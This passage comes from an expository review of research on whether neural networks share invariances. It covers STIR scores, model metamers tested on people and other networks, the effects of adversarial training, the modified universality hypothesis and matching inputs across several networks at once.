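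They also simulated a model that its developers keep updating, by training a ResNet18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then 10,000, and so on up to 45,000, with 100 passes through the data each time. They compared each network with the one before it, in both directions. With the older network as the reference, STIR measures how well the update preserved the old invariances. With the newer one as the reference, a low score means the update introduced invariances the old network lacked.

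Both scores rose as the training set grew and then levelled off, under both standard and adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues conclude that adding data has diminishing returns for shared invariance. But the overlap between successive training sets also grew. The second network shared half of its training images with the first, and the last shared eight ninths with its predecessor. Larger training sets also meant more weight updates, since the number of passes was fixed. To separate these effects, an experimenter could compare two networks trained on equally large sets with no images in common, and then increase both sets together.

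*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that overlap matters, at least for ordinary similarity. It covers vision, language and diffusion models, and finds that models tend to become more similar when they share more training data or more of the task. The effect was clearest for vision and classification models.

A high STIR score between successive versions would not show that an update is safe. If the old network ignored something important, such as a small obstacle on a road, an update that fixed this would lower STIR with the old network as the reference.

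### Residual networks and VGG networks

Nanda and colleagues compared architectures by training ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19, each from two random seeds and with both standard and adversarial training. They compared only the penultimate layers. Under either training method, the residual networks shared more invariances with one another than the other networks did. Sharing was lower between networks trained by different methods, but high among adversarially trained networks, even across architectures.

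They describe the sharing among residual networks as high under standard training too, but "high" is relative, since two standard copies of ResNet18 scored about 0.6. Shortcut connections may not be responsible, because ResNets and VGG networks also differ in other ways, including depth, and the experiment included only two members of each family. Removing the shortcuts from a ResNet and repeating the test would isolate their effect.

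A much larger study of ordinary images found little influence of architecture. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each network, they built a table of how similarly it represented every pair of photographs, then broke the table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns every photograph a non-negative number, and might, for example, give high values to pictures of food. They scored each dimension by how closely it matched its best counterpart in every other network, using each counterpart only once. A score near 1 means that the dimension recurs across networks, and a score near 0 means that any match is no better than chance.

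They then averaged the scores within each network and looked for design choices that affected the average. Among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet task, the differences between convolutional networks, transformers and two other types were not statistically significant. Neither parameter count nor ImageNet accuracy correlated with the average. Networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21K scored no higher than matched networks trained on standard ImageNet. The training task did matter in one group of ResNet-50 networks, where recognising objects or scenes produced more widely shared dimensions than tasks such as removing noise.

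These findings are compatible with the 2022 result because the two studies measured different things. Mahner and colleagues averaged each network's match with all the others, so residual networks and VGG networks could each match their own family especially well without either family having a higher average. Two networks can also share a dimension on ordinary photographs but be invariant to different changes to them, as the ear and tail detectors are.

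### How much adversarial training

Nanda and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps per image during adversarial training. They trained one ResNet18 with the usual ten steps, another with a single step, and a third with standard training. The three models classified 51.5, 34.6 and 0 per cent of attacked images correctly. Their order was reversed on unaltered images, at 80.4, 87.2 and 95.0 per cent.

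| Reference | Target | Ordinary CKA | STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | One step | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| One step | Ten steps | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Ten steps | Standard | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Standard | Ten steps | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| One step | Standard | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Standard | One step | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The network trained with one attack step was clearly less robust than the one trained with ten, but the two shared nearly as many invariances as a pair both trained with ten steps, for which STIR was about 0.94. Weak adversarial training was apparently enough to produce most of the agreement.

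By ordinary CKA, the one-step network was closer to the standard network than the ten-step network was, as its intermediate robustness would suggest, but by STIR it was no closer. With a standard target, the two networks' STIR scores were practically equal, at 0.52 and 0.51. With a standard reference, the one-step network scored lower than the ten-step network, although its score of 0.34 varied by 0.05 between runs. With only one network of each kind, such small differences could come from chance in training.

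### Which kind of robust training

Several training methods produce networks that resist small perturbations, and Nanda and colleagues compared three on ResNet18. AT is standard adversarial training. TRADES trains the network on unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack changes its predictions. MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. The three networks had similar accuracy, both on ordinary images and under attack.

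Networks trained for robustness by different methods shared invariances only moderately, with fitted lines at around 0.5 across the layers, although in one place Nanda and colleagues exclude the pair of AT and TRADES from this description. Two AT networks with different starting weights scored far higher. Nanda and colleagues therefore attribute the low scores to the methods rather than to chance, and conclude that the methods achieve the same robustness in very different ways.

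This is possible because robustness covers only a small region around each image. The attacks could change an image by a distance of at most 1. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a noise image is roughly 20 units from a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, so the search for a matched input usually begins far outside that region. The training objective does not require two robust networks to behave alike outside it. On this view, the high agreement between two AT networks is the result that needs explaining.

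The evidence that the training methods are responsible has gaps. Nanda and colleagues report how well two networks with different starting weights agree for AT, but not for TRADES or MART. If two MART networks also scored 0.5 with each other, the low score between MART and AT could reflect MART's variability from run to run. The result also depends on the architecture. With VGG16, networks trained with the three methods shared much more invariance, and only the pair of AT and MART was noticeably lower. The paper also gives conflicting values for $\beta$, which controls the balance between accuracy and robustness in TRADES and MART. It is 0.1 in the main text and 1.0 in the appendix.

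### The modified universality hypothesis

If adversarial training makes networks of different designs agree, robust networks may all arrive at much the same solution. Some researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks had already conjectured that all networks trained for a task learn similar features. This stronger claim is called the universality hypothesis. In 2022, *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* presented evidence for a weaker version, the modified universality hypothesis, which states that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture, starting weights and training settings.

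The argument is that robustness narrows the range of functions a network can learn. Many functions label ordinary photographs correctly, and a network's architecture may influence which one it learns. Far fewer also keep the right label under every small perturbation, so networks with different architectures have less room to differ. If the remaining functions are similar enough, researchers could study one robust network in detail and apply what they learn to other robust networks. Jones hoped that this would also help explain adversarial robustness.

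Inverted-image CKA was low between standard ImageNet networks with different architectures but rose as the networks became more robust. According to Jones, making a network more robust increased its similarity to networks of every other architecture, including networks without robust training.

Nanda and colleagues' results for ResNet18 conflict with this last claim. Two standard copies had higher STIR scores, in both directions, than a standard and an adversarially trained copy did, so robustness in only one network went with less sharing. Differences in dataset, seeds or measure could explain the conflict, as could the fact that Jones compared different architectures while these networks shared one. The benefit of making only one network robust is therefore less certain than that of making both robust.

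Jones and his colleagues also found that the representation of a robust network, whatever its architecture, overlapped with those of many non-robust networks, but not equally in both directions. They concluded that the representations of the two kinds of network are highly entangled.

Such an asymmetry could arise if robust networks use only some of the features that standard networks use. Suppose a robust network recognises a fish by its fins, while a standard network uses both the fins and a faint pattern in the scales. Matching the robust network adds fins to the seed, and the standard network responds to them. Matching the standard network may change little except the faint pattern, to which the robust network does not respond. The scores for the mixed ResNet18 pair differ slightly in the direction this account predicts.

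### A test on three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2025. They saw three limitations in the earlier evidence: it concerned representations rather than predictions, much of it relied on linear CKA, and all of it came from ImageNet.

Their networks were convolutional and trained on three datasets. They used seven architectures for the full ImageNet1k, including four sizes of ResNet, a DenseNet and a VGG network. They used four for ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes, and seven for CIFAR-10. The strength of adversarial training, $\epsilon$, is the maximum length of the perturbations allowed during training. Its values were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3 on the two ImageNet datasets, but only went up to 1 on CIFAR-10, whose images are smaller. A few combinations of architecture and strength were missing on ImageNet1k. They compared only networks trained on the same dataset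 with the same $\epsilon$, so the test provides no evidence about the asymmetric overlap.

The study used linear CKA and three other measures of similarity between representations. Rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of overall scale don't affect any of the four, but the measures differ in which other changes affect them.

Orthogonal Procrustes scales the two tables of activations, $R$ and $R'$, to the same size and finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one as close as possible to the other:

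$$d(R, R') = \min_{Q} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{2 - d}{2}$$

Both tables have length 1 after scaling, so $d$ can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$ and the similarity can't fall below 0.29. A score of 0.5 is therefore in the lower half of the possible range.

Jaccard similarity measures local agreement. It finds each image's ten nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number the two lists share by the number of distinct neighbours across both. If five of the ten are the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Representation topology divergence compares the shapes the points form, such as separate clusters and loops. It has no upper limit, so its trend is informative but any single value is hard to interpret.

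Klabunde and colleagues compared two networks' predictions by recording how often they chose the same class. They also compared the full class probabilities using a score, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, that equals 1 when the probabilities are identical.

### Inverted images and ordinary images

The results on inverted images favoured the hypothesis. As $\epsilon$ rose, the networks' predictions became more alike on ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10, and their representations became more alike on all three datasets. The networks still differed clearly at the highest $\epsilon$.

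Predictions converge on images inverted through a robust network because the inversion adds visible parts of the original, which a second network can recognise. Images inverted through a standard network look almost identical to their seeds. If the seed shows a toucan and the original a cat, the reference network will tend to label the result "cat" while a second network still labels it "toucan".

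Results on ordinary images were less consistent. On ImageNet1k, representational similarity rose with robustness by all four measures, so the earlier result was not an artefact of CKA. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only the Jaccard scores correlated significantly with robustness. Similarity was high on ImageNet100 but much lower on CIFAR-10.

Neither exception is strong evidence against the hypothesis. Four architectures form only six pairs, so the ImageNet100 test had little power to detect a trend, and similarity that is already high has little room to rise. On CIFAR-10, some of the networks were not very accurate. Accuracy ranged from 81 to 94 per cent with standard training, where the larger residual networks did worse than ResNet18, and from 57 to 86 per cent at $\epsilon = 1$. Klabunde and colleagues used nearly the same training recipe as for ImageNet, which may not have suited the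 larger networks. Networks that have learned a task to such different degrees might be dissimilar however robust they are.

### Why agreement on labels fell

On ordinary images, robust networks agreed less on labels on average as $\epsilon$ rose, and the scores based on class probabilities became more variable. This was the most surprising result, because networks that converged on one solution should increasingly give the same labels.

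Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images, and two networks can be wrong in different ways. Klabunde and colleagues found that differences in accuracy between networks had not forced agreement down, because the observed agreement was well below the highest possible values. But the lowest possible agreement also falls when accuracy falls, so the same level of agreement means different things at different accuracies.

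With standard training, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it had accuracies of 75.8 and 77.0 per cent on ImageNet1k. Both must be right on at least 52.8 per cent of the images, so their agreement has to lie between 52.8 and 98.8 per cent. At $\epsilon = 3$, the accuracies were 62.8 and 66.9 per cent, and the possible range was 29.7 to 95.9 per cent. If agreement had fallen from 80 per cent with standard training to 70 per cent at $\epsilon = 3$, it would have risen slightly relative to the possible range, from 59 to 61 per cent of the way up.

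Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement did increase when measured in this relative way. They gave the finding little weight because the lower limit is unrealistic. Two networks would reach it only if they were right on the same images as rarely as possible and never made the same mistake. That objection to the scale is fair, but we should still expect agreement to fall somewhat whenever accuracy drops, so the raw trend overstates how far robust networks diverge. The raw trend does rule out the strict form of the hypothesis, in which robust networks would make nearly the same predictions.

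### Retraining the last layer

On ImageNet1k, then, the networks' representations became more alike while their predicted labels became less alike. Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether the representations differed on just the images that the networks labelled differently, but found no such difference large enough to explain the disagreement. The remaining candidate was the classifier, the final layer that turns a representation into class scores.

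Two networks with identical representations at the penultimate layer would score perfectly on every measure of similarity there, but their final layers can still make them disagree. Suppose both represent an image as $(3, 2)$. One uses the first number as its score for "cat" and the second as its score for "dog", and answers "cat". The other does the same but doubles the second number, so it gets 4 for "dog" and answers "dog".

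To test this explanation, Klabunde and colleagues took the ImageNet1k networks with $\epsilon = 3$, replaced each network's classifier, and trained only the new one from scratch for 30 passes through the ordinary training images. The new classifiers were less accurate than the old ones and lost some of the networks' robustness, which would normally reduce agreement. Yet they agreed with one another more than the original classifiers did, and more than standard networks do. The only exceptions were pairs that included ResNet18, whose new classifier performed poorly.

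Much of the disagreement therefore arose in the last layer, and the representations could support more uniform predictions. If one network's representation $r'$ is a rotated, scaled and shifted copy of another's representation $r$, so that $r' = cQr + t$, then for any classifier $Wr + b$ on $r$, a classifier on $r'$ with weights $WQ^{\top}/c$ and a suitable constant gives exactly the same scores. Fitting a linear classifier to fixed representations is also a convex problem, so training does not get stuck in different local minima. Two networks with nearly equivalent representations should therefore end up with classifiers that behave nearly alike.

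Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge. Earlier work found that layers settle roughly in order from input to output. If so, the classifiers of two networks receive similar inputs only late in training. But the new classifiers also had a different objective, because they learned from ordinary images rather than attacked ones. Either change could have increased agreement, and training new classifiers on attacked images would help separate their effects. Retraining the classifiers of standard networks would show whether retraining increases agreement only when the networks are robust.

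Klabunde and colleagues conclude that some parts of networks are universal and others are not. Researchers who study one robust network in place of many are more likely to find that results about how it forms its representation carry over to the others than results about its individual decisions.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Another way to compare networks is to find the input changes they respond to most. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) does this for networks that predict human brain activity. Each model consists of an image network with fixed weights and a linear regression from one of that network's layers to brain activity.

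The brain data came from scans of four people who each viewed the same 1,000 photographs three times. McNeal and Ratan Murty predicted responses in three regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. They used 14 existing networks, as well as versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training. The models predicted brain activity about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer one to another.

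They then searched for imperceptible perturbations that would change a model's predicted response as much as possible. In the standard models, such a change to a picture of a face could push the prediction for the face region far outside its expected range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The adversarially trained models were much more stable.

McNeal and Ratan Murty tested whether the models were fragile in the same way by applying perturbations made for one model to the others. Perturbations that strongly disrupted one standard model had little effect on other standard models or on adversarially trained ones. Perturbations made for adversarially trained models transferred somewhat better, but they all affected other models less than the model they were made for.

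A single perturbation reveals only one direction of sensitivity. For a fuller comparison, they computed the Jacobian of the predicted responses of 50 voxels, the small volumes of brain tissue that a scanner measures. It determines up to 50 independent directions in which a small change to the image alters the responses. Let $v_{i,1}$ be the direction to which model $i$ is most sensitive. The simplest measure of overlap between two models is

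$$\lvert v_{i,1}^{\top} v_{j,1} \rvert$$

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was close to zero for the standard models. Two further measures, which took in all 50 directions of one or both models, were also low.

The invariances of adversarially trained models overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of standard models. The adversarially trained models were all versions of ResNet-50, while the standard models had many different architectures, so a shared architecture may explain some of the extra overlap.

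### How shared sensitivity differs from shared invariance

Two models share a sensitivity if the same change alters both of their outputs, and they share an invariance if the same change alters neither. Comparing two models' strongest sensitivities can give a very different result from comparing their invariances.

Take inputs with three coordinates again. If $m_1$ outputs $(10x_1, x_2)$ and $m_2$ outputs $(x_1, 10x_2)$, their most sensitive directions are perpendicular, so the overlap is 0. Yet both discard only $x_3$, and they share all their invariances. Now let $m_2$ output $(10x_1, x_3)$ instead. The most sensitive directions coincide, but each model is invariant to a coordinate that affects the other. (STIR would hardly notice this either. It would be 0.9999, because CKA gives so much weight to the large first coordinate.)

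Comparing every direction of sensitivity, not just the strongest, brings the two closer together. For small changes, the directions a model does not respond to are exactly those perpendicular to all the directions it does respond to, but there are far more directions of invariance than of sensitivity. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. A model of 50 voxels is sensitive to at most 50 independent directions, so any two such models share at least 150,428 independent directions of local invariance, even if their sensitivities do not overlap at all. A small random change will usually affect neither model much, as the control with shuffled noise confirmed.

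Low overlap still guarantees that some perturbations strongly affect one model but not the other. If a perturbation strongly affects model A but not model B, the original and perturbed images are a nearly matched pair for B, but A represents them differently. In the cross-model test, B is the reference and A is the target. Each failed transfer is a local counterexample to shared invariance, much like the pairs that an adversarial search produces.

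Read this way, the transfer results show the opposite asymmetry to the one found with STIR. Perturbations made for standard models barely affected adversarially trained ones, so they form pairs that the adversarially trained model represents alike and the standard model does not. Pairs that only the standard model represents alike were harder to obtain. Close to an image, the adversarially trained model therefore shares more of the standard model's invariances than vice versa. By contrast, for the mixed ResNet18 pair, STIR was higher with the adversarially trained network as the reference, which means that the standard network shared more of the other's invariances.

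The difference probably comes mostly from how far the test inputs are from photographs. Adversarial training makes a network less responsive to small changes, so a robust network is also invariant to nearly all the small changes to an image that don't affect a standard network. STIR's matched inputs start as noise, far from any photograph, where adversarial training doesn't make the robust network share the standard network's invariances.

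## People and other models judging the same inputs

STIR compares activations inside the target model. When the targets are people, the experimenter can only show them the matched inputs and record their answers, because nobody can record everything a brain does with a picture. The experimenter can also test a second network this way by looking only at its labels.

People's answers give less information than activations do, because a person may call both a photograph and its matched input "dog" even if their brain represents the two very differently.

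### Why people name the input

In colour research, people judge whether two lights look the same. Feather and colleagues used a more lenient test, asking people what each matched input showed. People can tell two images apart by anything they see, such as the shade of the grass behind a dog, but the network learned only to name the dog. A network that reproduced human object recognition exactly could therefore fail the same-or-different test. A network that fails the lenient test would also fail the same-or-different test, because anyone who can't find a dog in the matched input can easily tell it from a photograph of a dog.

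Let $C(x)$ be the set of inputs that people put in the same class as $x$. If the network $m_1$ has only invariances that human recognition also has, then

$$\mathrm{IRI}(x; m_1) \subseteq C(x)$$

If people recognise $x$ itself, one matched input they can't recognise is enough for the network to fail this test. Passing is necessary for sharing human invariances but not sufficient. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only matched input is the original, yet it would have none of the invariances that let people recognise a dog in any pose. The network is the reference here and the person is the target, so a pass doesn't show that the network ignores what people ignore. With classes as broad as "dog", a matched input for a terrier could look like a poodle and still pass.

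Failure shows only that a layer's representation can't by itself explain how people recognise things. The brain may still use that representation for something else. Feather and colleagues give the example of time-averaged sound statistics. There is considerable evidence that people use these in hearing, although a clip that matches a spoken word only in those statistics is not recognisable as that word.

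### Images and speech

In the image experiments, Feather and colleagues showed people a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300, and then asked them to choose one of 16 icons. Each participant saw only one version of each of the 400 photographs, either the original or a matched input from one layer of one network, so nobody could recognise a distorted picture by remembering the original. In the speech experiments, people heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Random guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time for images and 0.13 per cent for words.

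Participants were recruited online and screened strictly. Of the 417 people who tried the practice version of the image task, 341 passed and continued, and 270 of those also got at least 15 of 16 very easy trials right. These 270 were divided among 12 experiments. Six speech experiments had a total of 120 participants, who had passed a headphone test and similar screening. Most experiments had about 20 participants, a number based on a pilot study.

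The first image experiment used five networks trained on ImageNet, which ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. The second used five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised fewer matched inputs as the matched layer got deeper, and were near chance at the last layers. The networks classified these inputs as accurately as the originals. Many of the late-layer images looked like noise, and people's mistakes on them had no reliable pattern. Two speech networks gave the same result, with late-layer clips that sounded like noise.

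Poor matching is an alternative explanation. A reviewer of Feather and colleagues' 2019 paper pointed out that some matched inputs produced activations that correlated only about 0.9 with the target, and that deeper layers seemed harder to match. The 2023 experiments used only inputs that passed the success checks, and how closely these inputs matched the target did not predict which ones people could recognise.

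Feather and colleagues also tested two explanations based on training. The first was that learning from category labels causes the problem. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, typically by representing different crops of one image alike and different images differently. People mostly couldn't recognise the late-layer matched inputs of four such networks either, although some of these networks did better at middle layers. The second explanation was that networks rely too much on texture. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network depend more on shape, gave no improvement.

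### Robust training and the degree of robustness

Feather and colleagues found that people recognised matched inputs from five adversarially trained image networks significantly more often than those from standard networks. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not produce this improvement, so exposure to noisy images can't explain it. For every network, people still recognised inputs matched at late layers less often than natural images. The 16-way task also overstates how recognisable these inputs are, because people can often choose the right icon for a badly distorted picture.

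Speech networks improved as well. They begin with a fixed simulation of the inner ear, and perturbing the output of this simulation gave more recognisable clips than perturbing the sound wave.

If robustness itself caused the improvement, more robust networks should have more recognisable matched inputs. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73. Most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest, because the adversarially trained ones were more robust and their matched inputs were easier for people to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public collection, the correlation was only 0.31 (p = 0.099). With so few networks, a moderate link remains possible, but the degree of robustness is a poor guide to how recognisable a network's matched inputs will be.

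Two modified versions of AlexNet support this conclusion. One blurs its activations before reducing their resolution. This prevents aliasing, in which sampling fine detail too sparsely creates false coarse patterns. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first visual area and adds noise to their output during training. The two versions resisted attacks equally well, and better than ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised far more matched inputs from the version without aliasing. The improvement was large at middle layers and small at the last ones.

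Feather and colleagues found modest correlations between recognisability and how well a network predicted brain activity in two areas of the visual system, but neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Robustness to unusual pictures, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not correlate significantly with recognisability either (−0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks).

### Taking the person as the reference

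Feather and colleagues could not generate human metamers because their method needs gradients, which cannot be obtained from a brain. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead alters a photograph little by little, using a participant's answers to decide how large the next change should be. In each trial, the participant sees the original and the altered image for 200 milliseconds each, in random order, and then says which of them matches a third image. The altered images that participants cannot reliably tell from the original make up the set that looks the same to them.

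The method needs directions in which to alter the picture, but it doesn't need a brain scan. Kamao and colleagues took these directions from an adversarially trained ResNet50. They summarised the activations of an early, a middle and a late layer by how strongly each pair of filters responds together across the image, and kept three independent patterns of variation from each layer. People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on the late layer. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing.

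Feather and colleagues found almost the reverse, since people easily recognised matched inputs from early layers. The two results are compatible because the tests run in opposite directions. An early layer preserves nearly everything in the image, so it has few invariances that people could lack, and it does well when the network is the reference. Preserving so much also makes it register many small changes that people can't see, so it does badly when the person is the reference. The tasks also differ, since one involves naming images and the other judging how they look.

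However, the comparison between layers depends on the units chosen. Kamao and colleagues measured each change relative to how much that pattern varies across 1,000 photographs. Their method also covers only a few directions close to one photograph, so it can't find images that are physically very different but look the same.

### Other networks as judges

Feather and colleagues also gave the matched images and clips from the human experiments to other networks. The inputs generated from each network were classified by all the others for the same sense, which meant 28 or 29 classifiers for each image network and 16 or 17 for each speech network. The researchers then averaged the classifiers' accuracy for each layer of the generating network.

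Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer inputs from a standard ResNet50 or from its self-supervised versions. They did significantly better on inputs from adversarially trained networks and on middle-layer inputs from the AlexNet without aliasing, which people also found easier to recognise. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of speech networks, recognition by other networks correlated strongly with recognition by people. Feather and colleagues had already reported in 2019 that the two kinds of recognition deteriorate at roughly the same depth.

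Feather and colleagues infer from this that people fail to recognise the inputs largely because of invariances specific to individual networks. If all networks shared the same invariances and people lacked them, other networks would recognise the matched inputs and only people would fail.

They also use the result to interpret adversarial training, which they argue removes some of the invariances a network doesn't share with other networks. The matched inputs became easier for other networks after this training, but would have become harder if it had mainly added new unshared invariances.

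### Are the invariances really peculiar to one network?

Some of the correlation comes from layer depth alone. Early-layer inputs look like the originals, so people and networks both recognise them, while late-layer inputs are often unrecognisable to both. Two very different judges would therefore appear to agree when compared across a range of layers. Comparisons at a given depth are more informative because depth can't explain the differences they find. At late layers, for example, adversarial training made the inputs easier for both people and networks to recognise.

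A high correlation also doesn't mean that people and networks recognise the same proportion of inputs. If networks recognised 20 percentage points more than people at every layer, the correlation would still be perfect. The difference could come from invariances that all the networks share and people lack.

Averaging over judges can hide an invariance that is shared only within a family of networks. Suppose 28 networks judge a set of matched inputs, and three close relatives of the generator recognise 90 per cent of them. If the other 25 are at chance, the average is only 15 per cent, which looks like general failure even though the generator and its three relatives share the invariance.

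The judging models were far from independent. They included many variants of ResNet50 and AlexNet, and most were trained on ImageNet. When matched inputs do transfer, shared architecture or training data could be the reason. Clips from the standard speech network transferred better than images from the standard image network, and Feather and colleagues suggest this may be because all the speech networks begin with the same simulated ear.

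Shared architecture and training data should make matched inputs transfer more easily, so failures to transfer are the stronger evidence that some invariances are peculiar to one model. The two standard ResNet18 copies tested with STIR also support this, since they differed only in their starting weights but often gave matched inputs different labels. Shared training data can't fully explain the successes either, because people, who weren't trained on ImageNet, also found the inputs from adversarially trained networks easier.

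An experimenter can separate the effects of architecture and training by holding one fixed and varying the other. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* compares judgements of facial dissimilarity from 864 people with the predictions of six networks that share an architecture but were trained on different tasks. The best matches came from networks trained to classify objects, to identify faces, or to recover the underlying causes of a face's appearance from its image. Networks trained on natural images usually matched people better than those trained on synthetic ones. The task and the data therefore affect how closely a network matches people's judgements, even when the architecture is fixed. The study measured perceived similarity, though, so it doesn't show which invariances the networks share.

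People might also have peculiar invariances. Another reviewer of the 2019 paper by Feather and colleagues imagined an image optimised to match the activity in one person's brain and doubted that anyone else would recognise it. If so, it would be normal for invariances not to transfer between recognition systems, including between a network and a person. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently run this experiment. They mainly argue in response that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made networks' invariances less peculiar, so a recognition system need not have so many peculiar ones. These results from networks don't establish how many peculiar invariances brains have.

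They also consider the possibility that the brain discards very little. It could encode an object's identity in some directions of its representation and pose in others, and use only the identity directions to name the object. Two views of a chair would then get the same name but have different representations. Such a system would have few strict invariances of any kind, so a network that merges very different inputs would be unlike it. Training on several tasks at once might encourage this kind of representation, because a network that must report both identity and pose can't discard either.

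### Asking which picture looks closer

A naming task needs originals with familiar names, and it becomes impractical with a thousand classes. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues avoided names by asking people about visual similarity. In their forced-choice survey, people saw a matched input and chose whether it looked more like the original or the random seed from which the search had begun. A second survey asked people to pick the original for each matched input from three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

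Each survey had 100 images and three participants, who earned $7.50 for a task that took less than 20 minutes on average. The table compares people's answers with those of LPIPS, the automatic measure of visual distance, for six of the 14 networks, all inverted without a regulariser. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched the correct original.

| Network | Forced choice, people | Forced choice, LPIPS | Grouping, people | Grouping, LPIPS |
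|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial ResNet18 | 96.0 | 87.3 | 97.5 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial VGG16 | 38.8 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet18 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 38.6 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial ResNet50 | 99.5 | 53.6 | 99.5 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial VGG16 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 91.8 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet50 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 38.4 | 35.4 |

A forced-choice score near zero is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because matched inputs from standard networks still look like the seed, and people correctly said so. A high score is easier to over-interpret, because a matched input needs only some resemblance to the original to be chosen over a picture of random noise. A score of 99.5 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the matched input and the original look alike.

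A vague resemblance is less likely to be enough in the grouping survey, especially in the version where the three originals were similar to one another. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained ResNet50 still scored 97.1 per cent on that version. ResNet18 fell from 96.0 per cent on the easier version to 87.8, and VGG16 only from 91.8 to 90.7, so the two changed places, although Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues write that the order of the networks stayed the same. With three participants, the change may be due to chance.

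### How far LPIPS departs from people

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues used the surveys to justify LPIPS as a substitute for human judges. Like people, LPIPS separates standard networks from adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10, it also ranks the four adversarially trained networks in the same order as people did in the forced-choice survey.

LPIPS scores were much lower than people's for the adversarially trained networks. LPIPS gave the adversarially trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 a forced-choice score of 4 per cent, while people gave it 39 per cent. For the three adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the LPIPS scores were between 36 and 46 points lower than people's. Judged by LPIPS alone, about half of the matched inputs for these ImageNet networks looked more like noise than like the original, but people chose the original at least 93 per cent of the time.

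On ImageNet, LPIPS also gets the order of the adversarially trained networks wrong, ranking VGG16 first when people rank ResNet50 first. The gaps between the networks' LPIPS scores are small compared with the spread of about 20 points across the four versions of LPIPS, so it can't rank these networks. It is adequate only for telling good networks from bad ones.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues compared many training methods using LPIPS as a substitute for human judges, who would have been too expensive. The best-aligned networks tended to have shortcut connections and to be trained without labels (self-supervised) on adversarially perturbed images, although they typically classified less accurately than supervised networks. Self-supervision alone had brought little benefit in Feather and colleagues' late-layer tests, so it may help only when combined with adversarial training. Because LPIPS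 only approximates human judgment, a survey of people would have to confirm any small differences between the leading methods.

### Matching several networks at once

If generated inputs are unrecognisable because they depend on the peculiarities of one network, inputs generated to match the original in several networks should be recognisable. Lukas and colleagues tested this in 2025. Their algorithm starts from faint noise on a grey background and takes ten gradient steps to match the original in one network, then ten in the next, and so on in rotation for 40,000 steps. The loss is the usual relative distance between activations, and the step size shrinks from 1 to 0.005.

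In the earlier two-pixel example, matching only the network that outputs $a + b$ to the original $(3, 1)$ gave $(1, 3)$. If we add a second network that outputs only $a$, and each turn lasts until the current network's output matches, the second network's turn moves the image to $(3, 3)$. The first network's next turn moves it to $(2, 2)$, and later turns lead to $(3, 2)$, $(2.5, 1.5)$ and eventually $(3, 1)$. Each network on its own allows a line of matched inputs, and the original is the only point on both lines.

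With real networks, the shared set is much larger than one point, but adding a network can shrink it and never enlarge it. Matched inputs should therefore become more recognisable whenever the added networks are sensitive to differences that don't affect the first one. Adding networks with exactly the same invariances would change nothing, so an improvement shows that the networks' invariances differ, though not whether they differ between individual networks or between families of networks.

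Lukas and colleagues compared six sets of networks. Transformers here are image classifiers that split a picture into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them.

| Set | Networks |
|---|---|
| Single convolutional | VGG19 |
| Single transformer | ViT-B |
| Convolutional | ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet50, ResNet18 |
| Robust convolutional | Robust ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet and ResNet18 |
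| Transformers | DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S |
| Robust transformers | Robust versions of the same four |

The researchers matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth. At the early layers, all six sets produced recognisable images. At the late layers, the two convolutional sets still did, and other networks could classify those images. Average recognition across the judging networks was 48 per cent for early layers, 55 per cent for middle layers and 42 per cent for late layers. In most of their previous experiments, recognition for late layers had been below 20 per cent.

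The comparison between one convolutional network and several is somewhat confounded, because the single network, VGG19, was not in the convolutional set. VGG19 might be a worse generator than the networks in that set. Running each of them alone would show whether it is.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

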